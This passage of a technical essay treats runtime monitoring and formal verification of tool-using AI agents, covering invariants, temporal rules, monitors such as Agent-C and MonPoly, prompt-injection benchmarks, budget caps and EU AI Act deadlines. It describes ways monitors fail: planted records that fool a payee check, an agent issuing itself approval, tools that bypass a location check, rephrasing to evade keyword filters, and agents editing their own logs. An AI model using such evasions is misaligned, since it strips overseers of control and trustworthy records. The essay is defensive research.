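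*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), by the same group, assumes a fully observed Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities. In its experiments on bank lending and college admissions, the monitors took less than a millisecond to update their estimates after each observation.

The bound on the mixing time excludes the coin-toss launch, because the behaviour of an agent that stays in one version forever always depends on how it started. The bound also excludes slow regime changes. An agent that behaves well for a million steps on average before switching to bad behaviour produces the same first 10,000 lines as an agent that never switches. If the auditor wrongly assumes a short mixing time, the interval will be narrow and miss the true value.

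### Proofs from a model

Someone with a model of the system can reason about all of its infinite traces at once, without waiting for a log. The usual tool for safety properties is an invariant. It applies, for example, to the monitor that receives cost reports late and allows a new step only if R + m(k + 1) ≤ C, where R is the reported total, k is the number of unreported steps and m is the highest cost of a step.

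The invariant is R + mk ≤ C, where R is the reported total, k is the number of steps not yet reported, m is the most one step can add, and C is the cap. It holds at the start, when R and k are zero. A new step raises k by one, and the monitor's rule ensures that the invariant still holds. When a report arrives, k falls by one and R rises by at most m, so R + mk does not increase. The true total is never more than R + mk, which proves that it will never exceed C. No log could confirm this.

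The condition "the true total is at most C" would not have worked as an invariant by itself. With C = 100 and m = 1, it permits a state with a true total of 100, a reported total of 79 and 20 unreported steps. The monitor would allow another step there, and the true total could reach 101. The real system never enters that state, because 20 steps cannot account for the 21 unreported units of cost, but a proof needs a stronger invariant to exclude it.

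The usual tool for proving liveness is a *ranking argument*. Suppose each fault leaves a queue of damaged files. The agent repairs one file per step, no further damage occurs during an outage, and the agent restores service when the queue is empty. The rank is the number of files left, which falls at every step of an outage and cannot fall below zero, so the agent eventually restores service after every fault. If the queue can have any length, no single deadline holds for all outages. The proof still establishes the recovery requirement, which no log could refute or confirm.

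The conclusion holds for the model, and the model's form determines whether a log can show that the model is wrong. Let K be the set of traces that the model allows, and suppose every trace in K meets the requirement. If K is a safety property, every trace outside K has a prefix that refutes the model. Any real trace that violates the requirement is outside K, so a monitor that checks the model will detect every violation, even if no prefix can refute the requirement itself.

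In the queue example, whether a finite record can refute the model depends on what the agent logs. If the agent records a queue of 300 files when a fault appears, an outage that lasts longer than 300 repairs would take refutes the model. If it does not record the queue's length, an outage of a million lines is compatible with a queue of two million files, and an endless outage would violate the recovery requirement without ever refuting the model.

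### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability.

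A verifier could establish a requirement over unlimited time even if no finite record could refute it. For example, it could use a ranking argument to prove that an agent always recovers, or show that the agent's long-run average stays below a limit. The company would then not have to replace these requirements with deadlines or windows that reject some acceptable agents.

But the company has to trust the world model. A proof of recovery is worthless if the model just assumes that every outage ends. A proof is more useful if it derives recovery from premises that can be tested against a log. The table sorts some possible premises about the server agent by whether and how they can be tested this way.

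| Premise in the world model | What a log can do |
|---|---|
| No step costs more than 1 | refute it with one line |
| An independent device restores service within 60 steps of any fault | refute it after 60 steps of outage |
| If service is not back within 60 steps, it never returns | refute it with a late restoration |
| Given everything so far, the expected cost of the next step is at most 0.10 | provide evidence against it, with a bounded risk of error |
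| The backup server eventually answers every call | neither refute nor confirm it |

Drift and updates affect every premise in the table. A log can support a premise about the agent's first million steps, but the proof is valid only if the premise also holds afterwards. After an update, the verifier has to check whether the old proof still applies to the new agent. The log must also be accurate. Gorostiaga and Sánchez note in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* that imprecise observations can make a property harder to monitor. An agent that can alter its own log could hide a violation of any premise in the table, so the auditor needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

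An accurate world model is much harder to write for an agent that deals with people than for a queue of damaged files. The model would have to include human reactions, other software and deliberate attacks, at least as bounds on what can happen. Wide bounds allow more traces, and if any of them violates the specification, the proof is impossible. Narrow bounds make a proof easier but are more likely to fail in use. When a log refutes a bound, the company loses the guarantee from that line on, although the agent may still be meeting the requirement.

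## Checking deployed AI agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as those that send email, delete files or transfer money. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result. A runtime monitor turns each call into an event with data attached, for example "delete, file 12, 14:03", and adds it to the trace. It then checks the trace against a formal rule and gives a verdict. If the monitor receives calls before they run, it can also block them.

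One possible rule is that an agent may delete a file only after somebody has approved the deletion. In symbols, this is □∀x (delete(x) → ◆approve(x)), where □ means "at every step", ◆ means "at some earlier step", and x is the same file in both places. The rule is a safety property because no later approval can repair an unapproved deletion, so any record that contains one is a bad prefix.

### Refusing calls before they run

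*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind called Agent-C. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation still satisfies the rules. If none does, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C rejects it and makes the model generate another. This test applies the definition of refutation used throughout the theory of safety, with the added assumption that every session ends.

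Developers write the rules from five templates, which fall into different classes if sessions can run for ever:

| Template | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | the agent never deletes the root folder | safety |
| Before | the agent authenticates a customer before it opens an order | safety |
| Exists | the agent creates a certain record | guarantee |
| Seq | the agent uses a resource and later disposes of it | guarantee |
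| After | the agent later closes every file it opens | response |

The After template has the same form as the recovery requirement. An agent with an open file can always close it later, so Agent-C never refuses a call because of an After rule alone. Instead, it checks the rule when the model tries to end the session, and marks the ending as an error if a file is still open. The end of the session thus serves as the deadline, so an agent that runs without sessions, like the company's server agent, has no deadline.

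Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 retail, 50 airline). The two policies they work through in detail are both safety properties. The agent must authenticate a customer before looking up an order, and it must send refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card. None of the templates adds up costs across calls, so they cannot express a rule on totals or rates. The table gives results for two models from 2025. "Useful" is the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy.

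| Model and tasks | Conformed, alone | Conformed, with Agent-C | Useful, alone | Useful, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A monitor that refuses every non-conforming call should produce full conformance, so the last two columns are more informative. They show that the refusals did not stop the agents from doing their work. On 17 additional retail tasks with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated policy to do what the customer wanted in 29.4 per cent of cases without Agent-C, and never with it. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

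### Replaying recorded attacks

A monitor can also check existing logs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed published records of attacks on agents through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal rules with data and time bounds. They used five rules, all safety properties, which each require earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing device settings.

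In the benchmark AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 1,931 recorded runs, and the rules fired in 1,354 of them (70.1 per cent). They also fired in 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3 per cent). The benchmark STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. MonPoly flagged that step in 347 chains (71.8 per cent).

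These rates are weak evidence about the value of temporal rules, because the logs contain almost no approvals. AgentDojo has none in 6,899 runs, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The rule "pay only after approval" therefore flags every payment, as would a plain list of risky tool names. In STAC, tool names reveal an approval in only 6 chains. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, where the user takes part throughout. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data.

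Neither attack benchmark records the time of each call, so nobody can use these logs to test a deadline or an hourly limit. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test such rules. One rule allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. On a log with operations at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly reports a violation at hour 5. The rule limits operations within a sliding window, so it is a safety property. The example shows that MonPoly can express such a limit, but not that deployed agents often break it. The study has no rule on a lifetime total or on recovery.

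The rules became more precise where the logs did hold useful history. A payment is more suspicious if the payee has never appeared in the customer's account data. Restricting the payment rule to such payees cut false alarms on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent of the runs without an attack, but also cut detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. However, an attacker can write into this history. A single planted line that looked like an account record made the monitor accept the attacker's payee in 94 per cent of the banking runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the monitor to trust a record only if it answered a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines they tested then worked, though the change would not stop an attacker who controls the account database.

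### A monitor for an evacuation planner

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, another group with the same lead author (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations and on two other simulated applications. The monitor applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, then checks where aircraft and patient records would end up, what had happened earlier, and the content of the free text in the documents. The call takes effect only if these checks pass.

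Every rule in this framework concerns the past or the present state, so each one is a safety property. None of them limits a total or a rate. Kekatos and colleagues say the rules cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", which is a liveness property. They instead measure recovery as an outcome, using 400 simulated missions with a simple scripted planner that did not know the rules on sharing patient records. Without the monitor, the planner broke a rule in 77 per cent of the missions and always delivered the record. With the monitor, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85 per cent. The monitor refused at least one call in 308 missions, and in 248 of these the planner found a permitted way to finish. In the other 60, it could not reach any permitted destination.

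A formal rule can omit part of the policy it is meant to express. For example, one policy requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within the hour. The formal version allows an aircraft to take off for an urgent casualty only if the casualty report is at most an hour old, so it applies only when the agent requests a take-off. An agent that never requests one never breaks the rule, however long the casualty waits. An agent that requests one after 70 minutes is refused, which makes the wait longer. A deadline checked against a clock would flag a breach at the 60th minute in both cases. As with other deadlines, a monitor could detect that breach but not prevent it.

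Kekatos and colleagues also designed nine attacks for each of two military applications. All of them succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded against its strictest setting, which also allowed all nine harmless runs. Since the same people wrote the rules and the attacks, their search for ways around the monitor is better evidence of how it might fail. They found three tools that placed patient records in new locations without passing the location check, so a run could contain a violation that the monitor never checked for. They also found that the agent could issue itself the authority that a rule required and then use it, which made the approval in the log worthless. Both defects could be fixed by routing every such tool through the check and recording who issued each approval, but the rules alone would not have revealed them.

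### Adding up costs and computing rates

Most of these rules depend only on whether something happened. Checking a cap or a rate limit also requires arithmetic, which plain past-time temporal logic lacks. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and related systems, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window. To monitor this limit, an engineer must encode the counting in a finite formula or use a language with counting and arithmetic.

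A small cap is easy to write as a formula. If u means an unauthorised change, then u ∧ ◆(u ∧ ◆(u ∧ ◆u)) expresses a breach of a cap of 3, and it holds at the fourth change and every later one. A cap of 100 needs a hundred nested diamonds. If changes can count for different amounts, or if old changes drop out of a window, the formula has to cover every combination of amounts or positions that adds up to a breach. A program needs to store only the running total to check a cap, or the times of the last hundred changes to check a limit of one hundred per window.

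MonPoly can count events within a window, as in its device rule, which fills the gap in plain temporal logic. Counting lets us express more limits, but no language can make a limit on the long-run average refutable by a finite record.

### Spending limits and the EU AI Act

Real requirements on AI systems include all these forms. The simplest is a spending limit, which is a cumulative cap. For example, LiteLLM, a gateway between agents and the companies that sell access to models, lets an operator set a maximum budget. For budgets in tokens, the units of text that models read and write, *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests a warning once more than 80 per cent has been used.

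Whether the limit prevents overspending depends on when the gateway receives the cost of a call. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents that overran their budgets, tested LiteLLM with a limit of $0.0054. The gateway received the cost of a call only after it had returned, and then rejected the next call. With a $10 limit and $9.90 already spent, a $0.40 call would therefore still go through. The system proposed in *Token Budgets* instead reserves an estimated cost before each call and refuses the call if the reservation does not fit within the remaining budget. The reservation again serves as a safety margin for late cost reports, and it works only if the estimate is never too low.

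The European Union's AI Act also uses a running total. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The statement "this model is at or below the threshold" is a safety property. A verified record of part of the training refutes it if that part alone used more than 10²⁵ operations. Confirming it requires knowing that the training is over. The threshold is not a cap, since a model may cross it, but doing so brings extra duties, and the provider may argue that its model does not present the risks in question.

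Under the first of these duties, in Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second alternative covers computation that the provider has committed to but not yet carried out. A provider that schedules a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows the total in advance and cannot wait for the count to reach it.

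Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The general limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days if a person has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All three deadlines are safety properties, and a record can refute compliance if it shows when the provider became aware and contains no report by the end of the period. An auditor who has only the system's own log may see the incident but be unable to tell when the provider became aware of it, and so when the period began.

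Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. Lawyers do not read this phrase as "at some point", which would make the duty a liveness property. A regulator can decide that a delay of 40 days was undue while the report is still missing. The duty therefore works as a deadline, but somebody has to settle its length case by case before a log can refute compliance.

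Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise a first report within two, five, 10 or 15 days, depending on the kind of incident, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The deadline for the final report has the same flaw as the evacuation rule, since the 60 days never start if the incident is never resolved. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

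| Requirement | Class | What refutes compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $10 | safety | recorded costs above $10 |
| Train with at most 10²⁵ operations | safety | verified training above 10²⁵ operations |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks | safety | no notice two weeks after the condition is met or foreseen |
| Report an incident within 15 days | safety | no report 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
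| Report an incident "without undue delay" | safety once somebody fixes the delay | no report by the date so fixed |
| Send a final report 60 days after resolution | safety, but only for resolved incidents | no report 60 days after a recorded resolution |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the duties for these until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

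### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose a company's contract for its server agent says, "The agent keeps unauthorised changes rare and recovers from faults." Taken literally, "rare" limits the long-run average and "recovers" sets no deadline, so no log could refute either claim. For an auditor to check these claims, the company has to set numerical limits for both.

For the first half, the company could allow at most five unauthorised changes in any seven days. An agent that made five on the first day of each week could still make 265 in a year, so the company adds a cap of 100 for the contract year. For the second half, it could demand that service return within 60 minutes of every fault. An agent could satisfy this with 59-minute outages separated by one minute of service, so total downtime needs a limit as well. Irreparable losses need a separate ban. Two more clauses ensure that the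 log can be used to check the other five.

The log must also contain the right fields. In their AgentDojo study, Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before the event, the state after it, and the trust domain, which records how far the source can be trusted. The clauses need most of these and a few others.

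| Clause | Log fields it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. At most 5 unauthorised changes in any 7 days | timestamp, actor, action, object, approval number |
| 2. At most 100 unauthorised changes in the contract year | the same |
| 3. Service returns within 60 minutes of every fault | timestamp, object, state before and after |
| 4. At most 10 hours of outage in any 30 days | the same |
| 5. The agent never deletes the last copy of any data | action, object, and a register of copies |
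| 6. A reviewer rules on every change within 48 hours | timestamp, reviewer, ruling |
| 7. The log receives an entry at least once a minute | timestamp from a clock outside the agent |

All seven clauses are safety properties, so a monitor with an accurate log would detect every violation. Without clause 7, a crashed logger would look like an inactive agent. The approval number must identify the exact change and the person who approved it, or the agent could approve its own changes, as the evacuation planner did. Like other refutable substitutes, the clauses reject some agents that satisfy the original sentence.

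Suppose a year passes without an alarm. If the log is complete and correct, the agent made at most 100 unauthorised changes, apart from any in the last two days that still await a ruling. No outage lasted longer than an hour, except possibly one that began in the final hour. Total downtime was at most 130 hours, the maximum allowed over 13 periods of up to 30 days. The agent did not destroy the last copy of anything.

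The agent could have made 99 changes and stayed within the cap, so the quiet year does not show that its changes were rare in the sense meant by the people who wrote "rare". The year also does not settle the agent's long-run average, which depends entirely on later years. It may not show that the agent can recover from faults either, because there may have been none. The auditor should therefore report the number of faults along with the absence of alarms. If the agent repaired all of 40 faults in time, and if faults are independent and equally hard to repair, the auditor can reject at the 5 per cent level any claim that the agent misses the deadline more than about 7 per cent of the time. If there were no faults, the year provides no evidence about how often the agent misses the deadline.

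If the monitor also blocks changes, the result describes the agent and the monitor together. An agent that attempted 5,000 unauthorised changes and had 4,950 of them refused would easily pass clause 2. The company would surely want to know about these attempts, so the log should include refused calls too.

### When a classifier judges the costs

Clauses 1 and 2 assume that somebody can tell which changes were unauthorised. When there are thousands of changes a day, a classifier often does this job, and it may itself be a language model. Classifiers make mistakes even on simpler questions. In the AgentDojo study, a keyword list sorted 54 tools into kinds of risky action. 90 per cent of its labels were right, and they included 84 per cent of the labels that human judges had given. With other reasonable versions of the list, the false-alarm rate on harmless runs ranged from 26 to 44 per cent.

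One could object that this removes the advantage of the cumulative cap. The auditor was supposed to be certain of a breach once the running total passed C, but if the amounts added to it are only guesses, so is the total. The problem grows with time, because false flags at a constant rate eventually push the total past any fixed cap, even if the agent never makes an unauthorised change.

This is a good reason not to treat a count of flags as a count of changes, but a finite record can still refute the cap, unlike a limit on the long-run average. To establish that the agent made more than 100 unauthorised changes, the auditor needs 101 flags that survive review, and people can check these one by one. Changes that the classifier missed cannot weaken the result, and neither can missing lines in a damaged log. A bound on the errors can also be enough. If there are 130 flags and at most 20 of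 them are wrong, the agent made at least 110 unauthorised changes.

Better labels do not help a finite record refute a limit on the long-run average or a requirement of eventual recovery. More review can reduce labelling errors in steps that have already happened, but later steps could still bring the average within the limit or complete the recovery.

Missed changes are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the agent stayed within the cap. A classifier that detects 84 per cent of unauthorised changes would flag about 100 if the agent had made 119, so if the flagged total for a year is just within the cap, the true total may well be over it. An agent or attacker who knows how the classifier works can increase the share of changes it misses. The evacuation framework checks free text against a fixed list of keywords, and Kekatos and colleagues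 concede that an attacker could get past this check by rephrasing.

If the company never defined "unauthorised", two careful reviewers may disagree about whether the same change counts, and more checking will not produce an agreed total. The company then needs to define what the cap covers before it improves the classifier.

The evacuation framework marks uncertain labels. It borrows the four verdicts of RV-LTL, but here "presumably true" and "presumably false" mean that a fallible component made the judgement, not that later steps could change the outcome. By default, the monitor blocks definite violations and refers presumed ones to a human operator. In its strict setting, it blocks both. In each military application, one of the nine attacks produced only a presumed violation, so the default setting did not block it.

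The company could likewise keep two totals for its cap, one for changes that a reviewer has confirmed as unauthorised and one that also includes flags still under review. With 62 confirmed changes and 45 open flags, the larger total is 107. The confirmed changes do not refute the cap of 100, but the company has good reason to pause the agent until reviewers have checked the open flags.
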